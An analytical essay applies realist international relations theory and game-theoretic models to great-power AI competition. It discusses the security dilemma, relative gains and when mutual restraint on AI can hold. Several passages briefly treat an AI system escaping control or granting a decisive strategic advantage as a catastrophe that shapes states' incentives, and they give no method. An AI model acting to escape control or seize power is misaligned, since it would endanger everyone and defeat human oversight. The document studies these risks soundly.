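# Realist theory of great-power AI competition: why rivals may feign cooperation, and when real cooperation can hold

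## What realists assume about rival states, and where AI comes in

Legro and Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, call realism the oldest and most prominent school of thought in the study of international relations. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition they call anarchy. They conclude that states must protect themselves, that they watch their rivals' strength closely, and that they can trust one another only so far. Applied to advanced AI, the theory suggests that great powers will talk about cooperation while they keep racing, meaning that they develop AI faster than they otherwise would to get ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind.

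In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, and this combination of cooperation and rivalry needs explaining. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, discussed the agreement alongside the tougher line on Chinese companies and noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

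A realist can see the agreement as sincere and the chip controls as consistent with it. Two states can both want to avoid a war that a machine starts by mistake, while each still wants better machines than its rival.

### Five assumptions and what follows from them

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has set out the reasoning in a form that is easy to check step by step. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, begins with five assumptions:

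- **Anarchy.** The world consists of independent states with no central authority above them. The word does not mean disorder.
- **Offensive capability.** Every state has some military power with which it can hurt, and possibly destroy, another.
- **Uncertain intentions.** No state can be certain that another will not use that power against it. The other may be harmless, but nobody can know this for sure, and intentions can change quickly.
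- **Survival.** The most basic aim of a state is to survive and keep its sovereignty.
- **Rationality.** States think strategically about how to survive. They sometimes miscalculate, because their information is poor and their rivals have reasons to hide both their strength and their aims.

None of these assumptions requires states to be greedy, and survival is a defensive aim. Mearsheimer is explicit that states compete because of all five assumptions together, not because of any single one. For example, two states, A and B, might both be building advanced AI.

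A's first reaction is fear, because B's programme may give B new ways to hurt A, and A cannot tell whether B means to use them. Even if A trusts B's present leaders, it knows nothing about their successors. If B attacks, A has nobody to call for help. Mearsheimer calls this the "911 problem", after the American emergency number, in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). The consequences of a mistake are also far worse than in business, because a state that misjudges a rival can lose a war and cease to exist, while a company that loses a contest goes bankrupt. So A has to be at least suspicious, however friendly B appears.

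Since nobody will rescue A, it must provide for its own safety, which realists call self-help. It may take allies, but Mearsheimer regards alliances as "temporary marriages of convenience", and a partner may later become an enemy. For AI, this reasoning favours having one's own chips and models over relying on access to someone else's. It also makes states impatient, because a state that loses in the short run may not survive to see later gains.

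The last step is the pursuit of power. The larger A's military advantage over B, the less A has to fear, so A would rather be ahead than level. Ideally, A would be a hegemon, a state so strong that nobody can seriously threaten it. B can follow the same argument, so it will try both to gain an advantage and to stop A from gaining one, even if neither state wishes the other harm.

Much depends on the assumption that states cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so anyone judging a rival's offer on AI has reason to examine it. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* shaped modern realism, held that anarchy and the wish to survive are enough to produce competition. Mearsheimer disagrees in the interview. He argues that if states wanted only to survive, and none had reason to suspect otherwise, none would have cause for fear. He quotes another realist, Randall Schweller, who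 said that security would be a meaningless idea in a world that had never known crime. Mearsheimer also accepts that a critic who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

The theory does leave room for agreements. Mearsheimer writes that rivals cooperate fairly often, and he cites the arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. But rivals worry about cheating and about relative gains, meaning what each gets from a deal compared with the other, and these worries limit how far they can cooperate. A deal can succeed if it roughly reflects the existing distribution of power and each side can accept the risk that the other will break it. Even then, it may not change the underlying relationship. The European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914, and then went to war.

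The Shenzhen agreement is therefore not evidence against realism. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't reduce either side's supply of chips or stop either from training a better model. Realists would be more surprised by an agreement that limited chips or training.

### The security dilemma

The argument so far doesn't explain why some rivalries are much more dangerous than others, since anarchy is the same for all states at all times. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, offered an explanation that many realists have since built on.

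The security dilemma, in his definition, is that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without this effect, as when a householder puts bars on the windows. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers saw clearly that a German fleet threatened them, but were slower to see that their own fleet threatened German trade, whether they intended it or not.

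How bad the dilemma gets depends, according to Jervis, on two variables.

The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage: whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory, or to hold one's own. This contains two separate questions. One is about money. Suppose A spends 100 on forces that could attack B, and B can cancel the threat by spending 50. B's purchase worries A a little, and A answers with 25, then B with 12.5, and so on. The sums shrink, and total spending levels off at 200. Now suppose that every 100 of threat takes 120 to cancel. The replies run 100, 120, 144, 173, and the race has no natural end. (The figures are only an illustration; Jervis makes the point in words.)

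The other question is whether striking first gives a state an advantage. In 1914 the continental powers believed that whoever mobilised first would gain an advantage the enemy could never make up, so a crisis left them little time to talk. Trenches and machine guns actually favoured the defender so heavily that the generals would have chosen to defend had they understood it, but their mistaken belief shaped their decisions more than the facts did.

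Jervis's second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. His best example is nuclear missiles. A land-based missile can retaliate after an attack, but it can also destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side has to worry about every missile the other builds. Submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were no use for hunting other submarines. A state that relied on them could let its rival build as many of these missiles as it liked, and could learn something about the rival's intentions from which weapons it bought.

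Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive means look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and crises tempt both sides to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Both sides can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this. |
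| **Offensive and defensive means look different** | No dilemma, but attack may be easy. States get a warning when a rival starts to buy offensive weapons. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

Jervis's article doesn't discuss AI, so placing AI in this table takes some judgement. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the team that repairs them and the team that breaks in. The same chips can train a model for drug research or for planning air strikes, and the data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. Studying a threat can also mean building it. Jervis noted that a state that wanted only to protect its own submarines had reason to research ways of hunting them, to learn what an enemy might be able to do. Similarly, a government may build a hacking model to test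 its own defences, but its rival will notice only that it has the model.

The promise on military decisions can be read as an attempt to distinguish acceptable AI from threatening AI. But the distinction depends on how a state uses its systems, which a rival cannot observe by satellite.

Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear, and the answer probably varies by use. In software, defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, but they must then patch every machine, while an attacker needs only one that was missed. At sea, the nuclear stability that Jervis described depends on submarines staying hidden. If AI could find them, the balance would shift sharply towards offence, even if the navy using it only wanted to locate threats.

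If this reading is right, AI belongs in the upper half of the table, but it is not yet clear whether it belongs on the left or right side. Leaders will have to act on a guess about that, as they did in 1914.

### Two kinds of realist

Realists disagree about how much room this leaves for restraint. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues that states seek as much power as they can get because only dominance makes them safe. Defensive realists argue that states seek security, and that restraint or cooperation is sometimes the safest way to get it. Mearsheimer counts Waltz, Jack Snyder and Joseph Grieco among them.

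Charles Glaser's "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994/95), one of the main statements of defensive realism, argues that a selfish state can have good reason to hold back from arming. Offensive realists, by contrast, tend to equate self-help with arming. If state A arms and frightens state B, B will arm as well, and A may end up poorer and in more danger than before. To see the case for restraint, A has to consider how B would react to its build-up, but it does not have to be generous or trust B very far.

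Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that a rational state should consider every means of becoming safer: building up forces to gain an advantage, limiting them to avoid the security dilemma, and setting up international institutions that make cooperation less risky. Institutions can supply information about who is cheating, save costs, and give a state a way to show that its motives are harmless. In this account, they have no power of their own, and states use them only when they are the best tool.

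The two men agree that uncertainty about motives drives the security dilemma, and that rational states would never compete if they wanted only security and knew this of each other. They disagree about whether a state can reduce that uncertainty. Glaser thinks it can, and argues that Western Europe and Japan did not arm against the United States after the Cold War because they were confident that it had no hostile intentions toward them. The example is weakened by another explanation, which Glaser reports, from William Wohlforth, who argues that other states did not try to match the United States because it was too strong. Both explanations fit the facts, and Glaser treats them as reinforcing each other.

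The disagreement leads to different policy advice on China. Glaser wrote in 2003 that offensive realists recommend slowing China's economic growth and prolonging its military inferiority, while defensive realists recommend more caution, including limits on missile defence and on the merging of American and Japanese high technology. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) tied the choice to the kind of rival a state faces. The standard response to a greedy state is to deter and weaken it, but the same measures may add to the fear behind an insecure state's behaviour. Glaser also wrote in GW Magazine in 2011 that China and the United States could potentially end up in armed conflict even if each wanted only to protect itself.

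Mearsheimer (2011) replied the same year in *Realists as Idealists*, rejecting two of the supports of Glaser's theory. He does not think that the balance of offence and defence is a useful concept or that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way. In the 2006 interview, he had at least granted that a state could in principle show peaceful intentions by building only defensive weapons, but he objected that offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart in practice. This objection applies even more strongly to AI than to tanks.

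In most of the reply, however, Mearsheimer accepts Glaser's theory for the sake of argument and considers what would happen to the first state that adopted it. Glaser describes how states ought to behave, and he admits that great powers have often behaved recklessly instead. The first state to show restraint might therefore have reckless neighbours. Such states are hard to deter because they sometimes start wars they are bound to lose, and allies may not arrive in time. The safest course for the restrained state would then be to become much stronger than everyone else, and perhaps to consider preventive war against a rising power. Mearsheimer concedes that this would frighten the reckless states further.

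This is a problem for anyone proposing that one country slow down its AI development first and hope that others follow, but it has two limits. First, Mearsheimer takes the premise that states are often reckless from Glaser, and says in a footnote that he himself often sees calculation where defensive realists see folly. If he is right, the first state has fewer reckless rivals to fear. The second limit comes from Jervis. A state that can withstand being cheated can hold back, watch what its rival does and catch up if necessary. How serious the first-mover problem is for AI therefore depends on how much a state would lose by being cheated for a few months.

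In AI, an offensive realist expects the leading state to hold the follower down, for instance by denying it chips, and expects the follower to keep trying to catch up whatever it signs. On this view, agreements will cover matters that don't affect relative power. A defensive realist expects behaviour to vary with the conditions. Denying chips to a greedy rival may be sensible, but denying them to a frightened one may confirm its fear and speed up the race.

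However, evidence that two countries are racing does not settle which school is right. Where offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive means, Jervis's peaceful states behave just like aggressors, so both schools predict a race. Their predictions differ when conditions improve. If inspectors learned to tell what a data centre was doing, or if defences against AI-assisted attack became cheap, defensive realists would expect more restraint, while offensive realists would expect the race to go on.

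Legro and Moravcsik accuse defensive realists of undermining the core of realism. Glaser replies that information about motives was always part of the logic of the security dilemma, and that a theory of rational states may need help from other theories when states act irrationally. That seems a fair defence, but a theory that can accommodate both racing and restraint is easy to fit to events afterwards. An analyst who uses it should say beforehand which conditions would lead to racing and which to restraint.

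### Why AI might raise the stakes

The reasoning so far would also apply to older weapons such as battleships. There are three reasons to think that AI makes matters worse, and the last is the most disputed.

AI is useful for almost everything, so a state that holds back its most capable AI may give up much more than it would by giving up a type of missile. It may lose medical research, industrial productivity and better intelligence analysis as well as military capability, and it will ask whether its rival is giving up as much. Limiting only the military uses is also hard, since a general model has no separate military part to remove.

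AI can also improve quickly, which increases the advantage a country gets from being a few months ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every year. A country six months ahead then has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes them four times as capable. Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because weapons allow rapid shifts in the balance of power, which can give the cheat a chance to inflict a decisive defeat. Fast improvement in AI would give the cheat that chance sooner.

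The most extreme lead would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A country could gain one through AI that does AI research. The country with the better systems would improve them faster, so its lead would grow, and at some point it might be able to disable its rivals' weapons or outproduce them. Offensive realists would see this as the hegemon's position and the best guarantee of survival, while defensive realists would see it as the worst case of being cheated, since the loser would have no chance to recover.

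The American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which Jervis recounts, followed the same pattern. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin of safety to let the Soviet Union move ahead for a while. Supporters answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about what to do, because they differed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

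Maurizio Tinnirello made an early connection between this kind of outcome and offensive realism in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, which discusses artificial intelligence and global hegemony together. He focuses on artificial general intelligence and possibly superintelligence, which he says could transform mankind and the planet.

There are good reasons to doubt that any country could gain a decisive advantage from AI. A rival with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can still destroy the leader's cities unless the leader can find nearly all the submarines or stop nearly all their warheads. Rivals can also copy methods, steal models or hire the people who built them. New weapons need factories, testing and trained crews, which take time even if AI can design the weapons quickly. These obstacles don't rule out a decisive advantage, but any one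 of them could prevent a lead in AI from becoming one.

The belief that the first country to reach some level of AI will rule the world can do harm even if it is false. Leaders who hold it have reason to race and to assume that their rivals are racing too. Jervis made a similar point about nuclear superiority, which he thought had little military meaning once both sides could retaliate. If either side believed that superiority mattered, it would matter, because the side that thought itself ahead would stand firmer in a crisis. Jervis also thought governments could weaken such beliefs by saying publicly and consistently that they did not share them. A government that describes AI as a contest for supremacy strengthens them instead.

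### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, argues that AI is not a weapon one can count and that the competition over it is not a standard arms race, though people often call it an arms race. The comparison with Jervis's arithmetic supports his view. In a classic race, each side counts the other's battleships or missiles and decides how many to add. AI has no such unit. One can count chips, but better software gets more out of the same chips, and people outside a laboratory may not know how much more.

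Much AI development would happen even without a rival great power, because companies build AI to sell it. High spending is therefore poor evidence of a race between states. Good evidence would have to show that a government sped up development, or dropped a precaution, because of what its rival was doing.

Scharre's objection is right about the label, but the danger remains. A security dilemma requires only that steps which make one state safer make another less safe, so it can arise without countable weapons. Having no unit to count may even make the dilemma harder to manage, since neither side can tell when it has enough and a treaty has nothing on which to set a ceiling.

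## Working out whether both states would gain from restraint

Suppose a rival offers to slow its most advanced AI work if the other side does the same. Before judging whether the offer is sincere, an analyst has to work out what each state would want to do if it could trust the other. A state may want to race even when it is certain that its rival is holding back, or it may prefer mutual restraint and race only because it doubts the rival. Both cases can end in a race, so they can look identical from outside, but inspections help far more when doubt is the only obstacle.

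Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models of the choice between racing and restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back too, and otherwise prefers to race. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

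### The same two states in different games

States A and B can each race or hold back. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 6, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as losing control of a very powerful system, is worth −20 to each state. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless a catastrophe comes first.

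The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do. If A races alone, it has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 20, for an expected value of 8.5. If both race, A gains 5 on average when there is no catastrophe, so its expected value is 90% of 5 minus 10% of 20, or 2.5. If A holds back while B races, A gains nothing and still has a 5% chance of losing 20, for an expected value of −1.

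The table gives A's payoffs for this case and for two more dangerous ones. B's payoffs mirror them.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / if both race | A races alone | Both hold back | Both race | A holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% / 25% | 4 | 6 | −1.25 | −4 | Stag hunt |
| 20% / 40% | 4 | 6 | −5 | −4 | Restraint is best either way |

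With risks of 5% and 10%, A prefers to race if B holds back (8.5 against 6) and also if B races (2.5 against −1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2.5, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. Proof that B is holding back would not change A's choice. Each state also has a motive to feign cooperation, since its best result is a pact that only the other state keeps. Inspections help only if B would respond to what they find, so that A cannot expect to race alone for long.

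With risks of 20% and 25%, A no longer wants to race alone. Holding back leaves A 2 better off if B does the same, but 2.75 worse off if B races. If p is the probability that B holds back, A does better by holding back when 2p is greater than 2.75(1 − p), or when p is above about 58%. A then has no reason to break an agreement that it believes B is keeping. Raising A's trust above 58% depends on what signals B can send.

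With risks of 20% and 40%, A would hold back even if its rival raced, because the added danger of joining in would outweigh the benefit. A government that believed these figures would stop without a treaty.

In this example, which game the states are in depends mostly on the danger to a state that races alone. Once that danger passes about 13%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If it is 20%, and a second racer raises the total danger above 36%, restraint is each state's best choice whatever the other does. A single estimate of how dangerous "the race" is therefore isn't enough to identify the game.

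Analysts who agree on every probability can still disagree about which game the two states are playing, because the game also depends on how much each state values winning. The two schools of realism differ on this value. An offensive realist would put it well above the value of mutual restraint. But a state that wanted only security might value winning at 6, the same as mutual restraint. Even with risks of 5% and 10%, racing alone would then be worth only 4.7 to that state, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

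### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far A has cared only about its own payoff, and not about the relative gains that worry realists. Joseph Grieco set out the realist argument about such gains in 1988 in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a critique of the view that institutions can overcome most obstacles to cooperation. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. If k is zero, only its own payoff matters. Grieco expected k to be larger towards an adversary than towards an ally.

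Under this formula, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma once k exceeds 0.25, although AI is exactly as dangerous as before. If both states hold back, their payoffs are equal and U stays at 6 whatever k is. If A races alone, it gets 4 and B gets −4, a gap of 8 in A's favour, so A's utility is 4 + 8k. When k is above 0.25, this is more than 6, and A wants to race even against a rival it trusts completely. If A holds back while B races, A's utility is −4 − 8k, which is still worse than racing.

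Smaller values of k also make restraint harder to justify. At k = 0.1, A needs to be 75% sure that B will show restraint, instead of 58%, and at k = 0.2 it needs to be 92% sure. In the most dangerous case, where restraint had been A's best choice whatever B did, any k above 0.125 makes A want to race if B races.

Greater danger weakens the effect, because a catastrophe harms both states and leaves no gap between them. If racing alone carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, k would have to exceed 0.71 for A to prefer racing when its rival showed restraint.

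k may not be a fixed trait of states. Three years after Grieco, Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that scholars had framed the dispute badly by tracing it to different assumptions about what states want. He instead linked a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces, above all to whether a rival could use its gains in war. An essay published by E-IR draws the same lesson from the debate, concluding that cooperation is feasible where fighting would do enough harm to the states involved to prevent it, and unlikely where it would do them little harm.

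Powell's approach lets analysts of AI competition investigate what a rival could do with a lead, instead of asking an unanswerable question about its government's temperament. With a modest lead, B can do little against A as long as A's missile submarines stay hidden, but much more if AI can find them.

Duncan Snidal accepted Grieco's formula and worked out its consequences. He found that when other states stand outside the arrangement, cooperation between two states is less difficult than realists suggested, according to CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database. The intuition is that a state that turns down a good deal to hold back one partner falls behind everyone else. This argument supports cooperation less strongly in AI than in trade, because two countries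 are far ahead of the rest in AI, and if they agree to slow down, the outsiders gain on both.

In an exchange with Powell and Snidal (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states care about gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof of his main result.

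Powell's approach seems more useful to an analyst, partly because it helps avoid counting the same fear twice. The example already gives a state 0 for losing and 6 for mutual restraint, and much of that difference is presumably the harm of being at the winner's mercy. Adding a large k would count that harm again for A. It is safer to include the harm in the payoffs and use k only for whatever they leave out.

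### How dangerous it is to race alone

Several researchers have modeled the AI race. They reach different conclusions partly because they compare racing with different alternatives, from careful development to no development at all.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, presents a deliberately simple model of two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will reach AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c, from the added danger.

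Let x be the chance that a careful country still comes first against an accelerating one, and let the prize be the difference between coming first and coming second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × prize > c

and in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if the inequality runs the other way. Suppose the prize is 10 and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The left side is then 0.3 × 10, or 3. Both countries will accelerate, even against a careful rival, unless they think the shared danger costs them more than 3.

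No value of c would make a country hold back against an accelerating rival, because the model applies all of c as soon as one country accelerates and the other cannot reduce the harm by being careful. In the running example, this would be like setting the risk at 20% whether one state races or both do. The trust that A needs would rise from 58% to 67%, and there could be no case in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. It would be reasonable if one reckless project is enough to cause the disaster, but too pessimistic if two are much more dangerous than one.

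They also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round and AGI may arrive in any of them. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off, because the returns from ordinary AI in the meantime count for more. Suppose the temptation to accelerate exceeds the shared cost by 1. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 1 more. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

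Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from premises that advocates of racing share. They assume that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises defeat the case for a race. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project finished. A system able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people controlling the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

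On this view, both states would rather have no ASI than race for it, so they are in a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) These payoffs imply that a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This helps explain why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

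The 11% follows from how Katzke and Futerman rank the outcomes. They treat a mutual race as barely better than losing, so a state that trusts its rival wrongly gives up almost nothing. Leaders who thought they had a fair chance of winning a race and surviving it would think they had more to lose by trusting wrongly. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman suppose that falling under a rival's total dominance is as bad as a catastrophe. If the payoff for losing in the running example, with risks of 20% and 25%, is changed from 0 to −20 to reflect this, the trust that A needs rises from 58% to about 85%.

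They also write that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer to have no ASI. But in the example, a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible, still left the states in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expected to do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. Their argument depends on the dangers being large for a state that races while its rival holds back. The danger of political upheaval would be large for such a state, and the danger of losing control might be too. The danger of war would depend on what the rival knows and is willing to do, since even a rival that had sincerely given up racing might bomb the racing state's data centres.

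Their own numbers show how a frightened state might reason. Suppose the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for America. A government concerned with survival will build it, even though doing so endangers everyone. An agreement would change this decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10%.

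The states could instead try to bind themselves with a commitment device, an arrangement that changes a state's own payoffs so that keeping its promise becomes its best option. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic device could outweigh a state's survival. In the example's prisoner's dilemma, racing beats restraint by 2.5 if the rival holds back and by 3.5 if it races. To make restraint the best choice in both cases, a penalty would have to lower a racing state's payoff by more than 3.5, which is over a third of the difference between winning and losing. States in a stag hunt don't need such a penalty, because evidence that the rival is complying is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman's doubt is therefore a much bigger problem for anyone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma and not, as they say, a stag hunt.

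Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, make a less formal case for the stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They point out that many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's use need not deprive another. They contrast AI with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. The running example can also produce that game, known as chicken. With risks of 5% and 30%, each state wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Babic and Wong make a good case for sharing medical or commercial AI, but it doesn't carry over easily to military AI, because two countries that share a model still can't both be ahead.

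### When one state is behind

The states in these models are evenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state be ahead and ask when each would gain from a moratorium on ASI. Most of the team are philosophers, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

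A state in their model either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so one state eventually wins even if both pause. The outcome depends on the size of the leader's advantage, what the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Four situations can follow: both states pause whatever the other does, both race, both are willing to pause if they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

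The running example puts the cost of catastrophe at 20 and the value of winning at 10, which makes a cost of 2 in these units. Putting that figure into Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with a winner that takes everything and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, shows how much a lead matters:

- If the states are level, they are in a stag hunt. It lasts for any cost between about 1.6 and 8.9.
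- If one state has a lead that would give it a 73% chance of winning at equal effort, the laggard wants to race even if the leader pauses. The leader would then rather race than pause alone, so both race.
- If the lead gives it an 88% chance, the leader pauses whatever happens and the laggard still races.

In both unequal cases, the lagging state is the obstacle because it would probably lose under careful development. With a lead that large, a mutual pause would hold only if the harm from a catastrophe reached about 3.6. The leading state may therefore accept a safety argument that the lagging state rejects.

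Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage or when the technology is more uncertain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) focuses on what rivals know about each other, but it likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

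*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, looks more closely at the laggard. In its model, states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, winning leaves the payoff unchanged, and losing lowers it by an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity. The model therefore always assumes that disaster is worse than defeat.

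A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. A hostile laggard that is close enough to have a real chance of winning will cut corners on safety, but may become more careful if it catches up, since it can then compete with less risk. Over a range of conditions, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If the product is high, a race with one side ahead is more dangerous than a tie. If it is moderate, a tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, neither side deploys the technology until it is safe.

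This bears on the offensive realist's advice to hold a follower back. Denying it chips might leave it too far behind to gamble, or just close enough to gamble recklessly. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general advice from the result, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap. In their model, more enmity never makes a race safer. Their results describe the safest outcome the incentives allow, so real states could do worse.

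They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example, with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions when each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that level the laggard waits, and above about 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore start a contest that the higher risk had prevented. The same thing can happen to A and B. If better engineering cut their risks from 20% and 25% to 5% and 10%, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. States that had trusted each other enough to hold back, and so faced no risk, would now race and face a 10% risk.

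### When each state can answer the other

Most of these games give a state little chance to respond while its rival is pulling ahead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when such a slowdown would be in companies' own interest. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

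Each firm can change its speed at any time and can see the other's progress. Safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls. While the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle, nothing goes wrong. Once it goes beyond that, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the AI gets further ahead of safety. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety, and "racing" means going at full speed.

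The result depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the top speed of AI development, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's capability grows. Risk is measured as the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety limit as valuable as the actual race, where the danger may grow over time. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, so the risk cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, pacing can last but unconditional racing cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

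This model has no prisoner's dilemma, because where the firms cannot sustain pacing, both would earn more by racing together than by pacing together. It differs from the running example because a rival can respond. In that example, A hoped to get 8.5 by racing while B held back. If B could see this at once and start racing too, A would soon get only 2.5 from a mutual race, much less than the 6 from keeping the pact.

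The result is less reassuring for states because the model assumes that profits rise smoothly with capability, with no point at which one firm wins outright, and that firms can see each other's progress. If a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage before the rival caught up, the rival would respond too late to deter anyone. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a time before releasing them, pacing becomes harder to sustain at middling levels of risk, so it depends heavily on how quickly a rival would notice cheating.

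Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. In their example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. Stafford and colleagues find that better safety could make matters worse, but they consider a different kind of progress. Theirs makes the reckless option less likely to end in disaster, which gives rivals less reason to avoid it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's lets a careful firm move faster, so it gives up less speed by being careful. An analyst who hears that two rivals are going to share safety research should ask whether it would speed up careful development or make recklessness less dangerous.

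### What the two governments believe

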